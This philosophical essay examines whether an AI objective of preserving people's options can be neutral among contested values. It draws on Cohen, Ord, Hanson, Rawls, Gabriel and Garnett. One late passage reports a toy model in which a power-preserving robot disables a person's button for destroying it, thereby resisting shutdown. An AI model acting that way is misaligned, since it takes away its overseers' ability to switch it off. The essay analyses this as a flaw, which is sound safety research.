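Conservatives seem like natural allies of a system that avoids irreversible change. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This is the same G. A. Cohen whose garden example showed that property rules restrict people. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, turns the view into a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing and y the value of its replacement, the replacement is justified only when

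y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight the existing thing has because it is that particular thing. Suppose a town could replace a medieval chapel worth 10 with a concert hall worth 12. If Δ(x) is 3, the town should keep the chapel. Cohen accepted that this makes conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value in order to keep valuable things.

A system that preserves options would also protect the chapel at first, since the town can build the hall later but can't get the chapel back. But it would be protecting the town's ability to choose, so if the residents voted next year to demolish the chapel, the system could let them. The conservative wanted the chapel to survive even if people later chose otherwise. The system might also accept an exact copy as a replacement, if its designers treat copies as the same option, but Cohen would not.

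Bader's main objection to Cohen is that the conservative's attitude is inconsistent over time. Once the concert hall exists, it gains extra weight of its own. If that weight is also 3, then looking back, the town lost 13 and gained 15, so it should be glad it made a change it was right to oppose. Bader thinks it would be better to treat existing things as having a status people must respect than to add value to them. A system using Cohen's formula would have the same problem, because it would score a change as a loss beforehand and as a gain afterwards.

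Other philosophers have tried to explain the bias without Cohen's extra value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that breaking these attachments is painful. On this account, a system could treat the chapel's loss as a harm to its congregation and give them a say. But the reason to keep the chapel would fade as the people attached to it died, while a conservative of Cohen's kind would still want it kept. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. Designers could apply this by giving old things more weight, but that would be another value judgement.

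Cohen also considers the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping them. Someone who believes that parents should welcome whatever child they have doesn't want a wider choice of genetic traits for babies, because she thinks having the option is itself harmful.

Other people want certain questions closed for good. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments to its protection of human dignity. Opponents of slavery don't want future generations to have the option of bringing it back. In passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord notes that one might conclude that we should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. Such a principle would permanently rule out deliberate human extinction, because extinction closes every other option. Ord prefers to delay the choice of extinction or require a large supermajority for it, in case people one day find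 that it would be for the best. Anyone who believes that no majority could ever have the right to choose extinction would reject his compromise.

### What a long pause would do to people's values

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a world which held back from irreversible change would not be a neutral place to think. Small local choices often add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. For example, cities spread out within a few decades because millions of families bought cars, though nobody had decided to rebuild cities around them. Preventing this kind of change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

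Hanson adds that people would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever. Hanson's own values are relevant to his objection. His book *The Age of Em* describes a fast-growing economy run by computer copies of human minds, and he has said he would prefer an unconstrained version of that future to endless reflection. Most people would probably find both unattractive.

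Ord's partial answer is that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection, which he compares to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries. People would delay only bold and potentially irreversible steps, and could take each one once they were confident enough about their general direction. That would remove most of the need for a world government that controls everything. It doesn't address Hanson's point that the largest irreversible changes often come from ordinary life, which Ord would leave alone. His long reflection would therefore control deliberate projects, such as settling space, much more than gradual change.

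*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that people would think less well without growth and competition. Firms that misunderstand their customers lose money, and armies that misunderstand the world lose wars. The essay argues that without these pressures, beliefs would spread because they are fun, flattering or useful for shaming opponents, whether or not they are true. If the economy stopped growing, people would compete over shares of a fixed total, and many moral arguments would become claims to a larger share. Its historical example is Japan during the centuries when it largely closed itself to the world, a period that, in the essay's view, produced no great advance. One country is weak evidence, and the essay is presented as an exercise in finding faults. It also assumes harsher limits on growth than Ord proposes.

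The essay identifies a group that would lose even under milder rules. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that international norms might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could conquer the others. Such a norm would restrict communities that value large families and countries that welcome many immigrants while people were still debating whether growing populations are good.

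A comment on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that many people devote their lives to a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. A long reflection would begin after humanity had dealt with its most serious problems or put them on hold, so fewer people would form their values out of desperation. Movements such as abolitionism might never have attracted many followers under such conditions. The comment treats this as neither good nor bad in itself. It also lists other choices that would influence the outcome, such as the order in which people hear arguments and how AI assistants phrase their advice, and expresses doubt that any assistant could be completely neutral.

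### Three replies on behalf of waiting

Supporters of option preservation can answer that everyone gains from avoiding mistakes. People who are certain of their values don't expect to find mistakes of their own, but they may well fear other people's. An agreement that nobody will settle the future could therefore benefit them all. Such an agreement would be easiest to make early, because the benefit depends on nobody knowing who would win.

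Another reply is that the winners can compensate the losers. This could work well for the poor, whose wish to hurry depends partly on how bad their lives are now. It could also help the sick, though not those who die before it reaches them. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence. For most people, waiting 50 years would then carry no greater risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. But he thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials.

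Compensation also fails for people who want something that money can't replace. Someone who would accept a large payment for the chapel does not value it in Cohen's way, and an activist who accepted money to leave factory farms open would be betraying the animals. A compensation scheme would therefore work better for people who treat their values as interests they can trade than for those who treat them as duties.

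Finally, people can make their commitments explicitly temporary, as MacAskill recommends. Anyone who wants to act would then lose less by waiting, provided the commitments end on schedule. Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that they would. People tend to put off a frightening step each time its date arrives. And if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group of leaders will prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time others will have replaced them. Temporary measures can last a long time. Britain's income tax still expires every April, and Parliament renews it every year.

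Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading developer pauses and uses up its own lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A well-enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work. But a treaty could make everyone wait for longer than a single company's lead, which Bostrom says is currently a matter of months.

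Any pause also needs a rule for ending it. Suppose 55% of voters want to continue the pause and major decisions need 60%. The pause will end if the rule requires a vote to renew it, but continue if the rule requires a vote to stop it. When neither side has 60%, the default decides the outcome, and every default favours one side.

Temporary commitments also help some of the losers at the expense of others. An expiry date helps a patient waiting for a cure, because the delay will end, but someone who wants the chapel to stand forever may see it demolished once the commitment expires.

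## Versions designed to avoid contested judgements

Defenders of option preservation could accept that every setting needs a judgement and look for judgements that hardly anyone rejects. For example, if a village keeps its train and bus and gains a ferry, the villagers have at least as much choice as before, however much or little a ferry matters.

### Comparing only menus that contain one another

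The rule in this example is set inclusion, which ranks one menu above another if it contains everything on the other and at least one more option, and leaves all other pairs unranked. With three options there are seven non-empty menus, which make 21 pairs of different menus, and set inclusion ranks 12 of them. It ranks the train and bus together above the train alone, but it doesn't rank the train against the bus, or the train against the bus and ferry together.

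For n options, the number of pairs it ranks is

3ⁿ − 2 × 2ⁿ + 1

Each option can be on both menus, only on the larger one, or on neither, which gives 3ⁿ combinations. In 2ⁿ of these the two menus are identical, and in 2ⁿ the smaller menu is empty, so we subtract both groups. Both groups include the combination in which both menus are empty, so we add 1 back.

| Options | Pairs of menus | Pairs that set inclusion ranks | Share |
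|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| 10 | 522,753 | 57,002 | 11% |
| 20 | about 550 billion | about 3.5 billion | 0.6% |

These shares are calculated as if every pair were equally likely to come up. Many everyday decisions only add an option or remove one, and set inclusion can rank all of those. It can't rank swaps, such as a valley for a dam, which are the decisions people argue about most. It can rank even fewer cases for a whole community, because one situation then ranks above another only if nobody has lost an option, and fencing a single field is enough to prevent that. Foster contrasts the "severe incompleteness" of set inclusion with the "profound arbitrariness" of counting.

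A system with no ranking of the options still has to choose what to do. If it leaves a valley alone, people who wanted a dam there lose, even though nobody has weighed their wishes.

Some people would reject even the 12 rankings. Regina is better off without the pub, and Velleman's patient without the choice of assisted dying. Set inclusion also ranks a country with a nuclear bomb above the same country without one. And designers can't apply it until they decide whether a red bus and a blue bus count as two options.

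Foster's rule ranks one menu above another only when every preference a person might have gives the same ranking. If people might want anything, this rule is set inclusion. Designers can rank more menus by ruling out some preferences. Suppose sick people in a district could go to a hospital, go to a faith healer or have no treatment.

| What designers assume about patients | Possible orders of preference | Pairs settled out of 21, including ties |
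|---|---|---|
| They might want anything | 6 | 12 |
| They all prefer the hospital to the healer | 3 | 16 |
| They all like the hospital best | 2 | 20 |
| They all rank the hospital first, the healer second and no treatment last | 1 | 21 |

Under the second assumption, the healer adds nothing for anyone who can go to the hospital, so a system could close the healer's practice without recording a loss. Under the third, the right to refuse treatment adds nothing either, so a law that forced patients into hospital would count as harmless. Many Christian Scientists prefer prayer to medicine and would object to both. The designers would have settled more pairs by leaving these people's preferences off the list.

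Foster also describes filling the remaining gaps by counting all the options that a menu is sure to match or beat. Under the second assumption, the hospital alone scores 2, because it matches itself and beats the healer, while no treatment alone scores 1. The system would then rank having only the hospital above having only the choice of no treatment, because hospitals are better than healers. That reason has nothing to do with whether a dying person should accept treatment.

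Another compromise is to allow a range of probabilities and act only when the whole range gives the same answer. In the earlier town example, the chapel scores higher than the market and cinema together if its chance of being a resident's favourite is above one half. A designer can therefore rank the two menus if the range is 0.55 to 0.7, but not if it is 0.4 to 0.7. Someone has to choose how wide to make the range, and that choice determines whether the chapel scores higher throughout it.

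### Goods that people want whatever else they want

A system could protect the things people need for almost any plan, which John Rawls called primary goods, instead of comparing sets of options. His list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) included basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. MacAskill adapts the idea to whole societies in an essay for Forethought, but lists optionality separately.

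Protecting primary goods avoids several of the problems with counting options. The system checks whether people can afford to travel, so nobody has to decide whether a thousand colours of bus are a thousand options. The prisoner whom the interrogator tortures for an hour has lost almost no options, but he has lost his freedom from assault, which Rawls counted among the basic liberties.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are not equally useful to everyone, because they serve individual plans better than ways of life that need a particular kind of community. Suppose a communal farm needs 60 workers and has 70. If a system raises everyone's income, 15 workers may decide they can now afford to live alone. The 55 who wanted to stay have more money, but they can no longer run the farm.

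A monk can refuse extra income, which is a good reply for people who simply want less than others do. The reply doesn't work for the farm, because the members who stay can't refuse extra income on behalf of those who leave.

Education raises the same problem. MacAskill compares viatopia to a teenager whose good education will keep her options open. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, although state law required attendance until 16. The parents believed that high school would draw their children away from Amish life. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later discussed the case when defending a child's "right to an open future". Two more years of school would give an Amish child more careers to choose from, but a community that lost too many of its children would disappear, and nobody could then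 choose to live in it.

In the 1980s Rawls began to argue that these goods matter because citizens need them to live together as free and equal people, rather than because every rational person wants them. This view of citizens as free and equal is a moral ideal, and some traditions reject it. He thought people with many different beliefs could nevertheless accept it, each for their own reasons, and called such an agreement an overlapping consensus.

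Gabriel (2020) applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs regard as fair, and that trying to find the true morality and build it into machines could lead to domination. His main example of an overlapping consensus is human rights. Some people support these rights because they think human life is sacred, others because they see the rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because the rights have worked well at reducing harm.

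This may be the most promising way to make option preservation neutral in its justification. A Catholic who accepts the Second Vatican Council, a longtermist and a small sect that fears its neighbours all have reasons to keep the future open, and none has to accept the others' reasons.

Gabriel also explains that rights which only forbid harm have wide support but don't give a system a goal. Rights to goods and services would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Set inclusion has the same weakness, since the comparisons with the most support cover the fewest cases.

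People can also agree on words while meaning different things. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed widely in how they interpreted these principles. Companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group. A promise to "keep the future open" could probably win similarly broad agreement, but Gabriel says a real consensus must last after people have seen the principles in practice. A conservative and a longtermist might both endorse the promise, then disagree when their town votes to demolish its medieval chapel.

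Gabriel considers a second idea from Rawls, the "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. He thinks they would want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they would want people to keep some control over it, since they would know they had their own lives to lead. He also suggests that they might want it to benefit the worst off first. These principles come fairly close to Heitzig and Potham's objective. But a woman who believes that obeying God matters more than choosing for oneself could complain that the veil removes the one belief that, in her view, should decide the question.

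### Garnett's three-part ranking

A measure can be neutral about some disputes but not others. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett applies this idea in looking for a measure of freedom that a liberal state could use. He calls a policy neutral about a set of disputes if it doesn't treat citizens differently on the basis of those disputes. The state could therefore be neutral between Christians and atheists but not between slaveholders and abolitionists.

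He collects five reasons for a state to be neutral about a substantial range of disputes:

- The state may be wrong about what is valuable.
- People can't know that their values are right unless others are free to challenge them.
- Everyone can benefit from the discoveries of people who try new ways of living.
- Acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life.
- It is unfair to force people to obey for reasons that they reasonably reject.

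Garnett thinks these reasons are important but not overriding. A state can still conclude that freedom of religion matters more than freedom to cross the street. So its measure should include what Carter calls specific value and also reward a wide range of options, whatever the state thinks of them.

He then asks whether range means the number of options or their variety. A state that allows marriage only between a man and a woman but offers a huge choice of fonts for the marriage licence gives its citizens many options but almost no variety. Variety also protects better against mistakes than number does. If you wrongly think that a blue car is your best form of transport, a train will probably help you more than a red car.

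But judgements of variety depend on what people find important. Most of us would say that a choice between baseball player and poet is more varied than a choice between two positions on a baseball team, because we sort careers by what people do in them. We could have sorted them by the first letter of the job title. Garnett therefore keeps a simple count of options in the measure, as a hedge against the state's own way of classifying them. The finished measure has three parts: specific value, variety and number.

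He points out that judging variety takes sides much less than judging value does. Two people can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of the same contraceptive, and still disagree completely about which choice is worth having. He also imagines a dictator who at first permits only what he approves of, and later permits a wide range of other things. The dictator still decides what counts as a wide range, but his subjects are much better off by liberal standards. This is a convincing reason to think an imperfect measure can be more neutral than no measure at all.

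The economist Robert Sugden denies that any measure could be neutral enough. He argues that counting options requires dividing them up according to what people normally want, which works against the unusual and original people whom a liberal state should protect. Garnett replies that we can work out what kind of opportunity to measure from our reasons for valuing it. We can argue about whether Carter's physical measure or another one fits those reasons best, but Garnett sees no obstacle in principle to measuring opportunity. His reply answers the claim that measurement is impossible, but it doesn't help someone whose original way of life falls between the designers' categories.

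The three parts also need weights. Suppose one town offers many similar office jobs and another offers a few very different ones, and designers score them out of 10:

| | Number | Variety | Specific value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office town | 10 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Mixed town | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |

Doubling the weight of number puts the office town ahead, 27 to 19, while doubling the weight of variety puts the mixed town ahead, 26 to 20. Garnett thinks the right weights depend on how strong the five reasons are, which people can settle only by "substantive philosophical debate". He doesn't say how to combine the parts mathematically.

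He also leaves open whether the reasons for neutrality must themselves be neutral. At least one of them isn't, because it assumes that acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life, which many people deny. His ranking would suit a system whose designers already accept liberal reasons for treating people even-handedly, but it wouldn't give a missionary who is certain of his faith a reason to want such a system.

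### Leaving the settings to a vote

Designers could let the public choose the settings. Gabriel gives several reasons to favour voting: it treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they chose, and gives a decision legitimacy that a good argument alone can't. He describes a proposal by Prasad in which people would vote on a system's basic rules, as they might on a constitution, and delegate the details.

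It is hard to tell which settings are only technical details. Most voters would leave Heitzig and Potham's parameter ζ to engineers, although it determines whether the settled town or the frontier gives people more power. Somebody also has to decide whether individuals or countries vote. If each country gets one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much say as India.

The order of the votes can decide the result too. Suppose the public has three equal groups and must choose whose options count:

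| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living people | Living and future people | All sentient beings |
| 2 | Living and future people | All sentient beings | Living people |
| 3 | All sentient beings | Living people | Living and future people |

Of the three groups, two prefer living people to living and future people, two prefer living and future people to all sentient beings, and two prefer all sentient beings to living people. If the chair puts two of the choices to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by deciding which choice to hold back.

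Voting on each setting separately causes a different problem. Suppose the first group wants to count future people and give the distant future full weight, but not to put the least powerful first. The second wants to count future people and put the least powerful first, but to discount the future. The third wants to give the future full weight and put the least powerful first, but to count only people now living. Counting future people, giving the future full weight and putting the least powerful first each pass by two to one. The resulting system counts everyone who will ever be born, at full weight, and uses a formula under which each additional person lowers the score. It has a stronger reason to prevent births than it would have had under any one group's preferred settings.

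Some of these problems are smaller in a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that matches the population, hears from experts and discusses a question before making recommendations. Its members can consider all the settings together and notice when they combine badly. But somebody else still chooses the question, the experts and what happens to the recommendation. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

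The rules in force while an assembly deliberates also matter. Ireland's parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2017 they recommended changing it. The ban stayed in force until after a referendum in 2018, and until then women kept travelling to England for abortions. If Ireland had suspended the ban instead, supporters of the ban would have said that the country was allowing killing while it decided.

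Designers would face the same choice on every setting. For example, while an assembly decided whether animals count, factory farms would have to either continue or stop.

Existing law is one possible default. It is familiar, and people in many countries have ways to change it, but a system that worked across borders would face conflicting laws. The more natural default for a very powerful system is to do nothing irreversible until the assembly reports. That is option preservation as an interim policy, and it requires someone to choose all six settings before anyone has voted on them, even if a procedure can revise them later.

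### Less partisan than the alternatives

A defender could drop the claim of neutrality and say only that option preservation takes sides less than other goals would. Suppose an AI system owned by a power company will decide whether to dam a valley, and 60 residents want the dam while 40 want the valley left alone.

A system that obeys instructions will build the dam if the company tells it to. One that adds up preferences will build it if each resident counts equally, but not if it decides that the 40 care twice as much, which makes the total 80 to 60 against. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that AI should follow our "coherent extrapolated volition". Gabriel explains this as the combined wishes people would have if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had become the people they hope to be and had spent longer growing up together.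 Nobody can say in advance what such a system would do with the valley. One that preserves options will probably wait, because people can still build the dam next year but can't restore the valley once it is flooded.

Obeying instructions requires the fewest opinions about what is good. A system that obeyed anyone who paid would take no side in religion or politics, but it would favour people with money. Gabriel adds that instructions can go wrong when a machine takes them literally, and that a system which acts much faster than people can't always wait for the next order. It would then need values of its own to act on when it has no instructions. He also thinks that it should refuse some instructions, so someone has to decide which ones.

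Adding up preferences looks more democratic, but a system must first find out what people prefer. Gabriel explains that the same behaviour can fit many sets of preferences. For example, a man who smokes every day may like smoking, or may want to stop and keep failing. To tell these apart, the system needs assumptions about how rational people are. Someone must also decide whether to count wishes to see others fail or wishes about a neighbour's sex life, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

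Coherent extrapolated volition would correct people's mistakes, which helps with preferences that come from ignorance. But designers have to choose whose wishes to start from, what counts as an improvement, and what the system does when people's improved selves still disagree. If a devout woman would lose her faith after learning more history, for example, designers might disagree about whether that was an improvement or a corruption. Conitzer's council, which would have to work out what ants would want, faces a harder version of the same task.

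| Goal | Judgements it needs | How easily outsiders can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Obey instructions | Whose instructions count, and which to refuse | Fairly easily, if the owner publishes the rules |
| Add up preferences | Which preferences count, how rational people are, how to compare people | Partly, because many are assumptions in a model of behaviour |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whose wishes to start from, what counts as improvement, what to do about disagreement | Hardly at all, because the improved people don't exist and can't object |
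| Preserve options | The six settings | Partly, because some are published numbers and others are in the world model |

Some of the judgements built into option preservation are easy to see. Heitzig and Potham found that their conditions for combining power over time allowed three kinds of formula. One adds up power across periods, one favours concentrating it in some periods, and one favours spreading it evenly. They chose the third, explaining that they want the system to reduce inequality over time, so critics can see which choice to dispute. The model's level of detail and its predictions of how people behave are much harder to inspect, since both would come mostly from training.

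But published settings don't always show what a system will do. Heitzig and Potham analysed a simple case in which a person had one button to pause a robot helper and another to destroy it, and the robot could disable either. For most combinations of parameter values, the robot would disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless it thought people were too likely to press one of the buttons or would lose too much without its help. This is a toy model with one person, and designers could add a rule that people may always shut the system down. Without such a rule, people who want to live without advanced AI would do worse under this goal than under plain obedience, because an obedient system would let its owner switch it off.

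The defender's best reply is that the losing side loses less if the system waits. The 60 residents who want the dam can ask again next year, but if the system builds it, the 40 who oppose it lose the valley for good. This is a real advantage over any goal that lets a system act permanently on one side's wishes. The advantage is smaller for people who can't wait, such as the old and the sick, and for people who want to close an option permanently.

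Rival goals could share this advantage. Designers could tell an obedient system, or one that adds up preferences, to take no irreversible step without a large majority. Such a system would leave the valley alone too, since 60% is a small majority. It would also let a village close its casino if everyone there wanted that, whereas a system that scored people by their options would count the closure as a loss.
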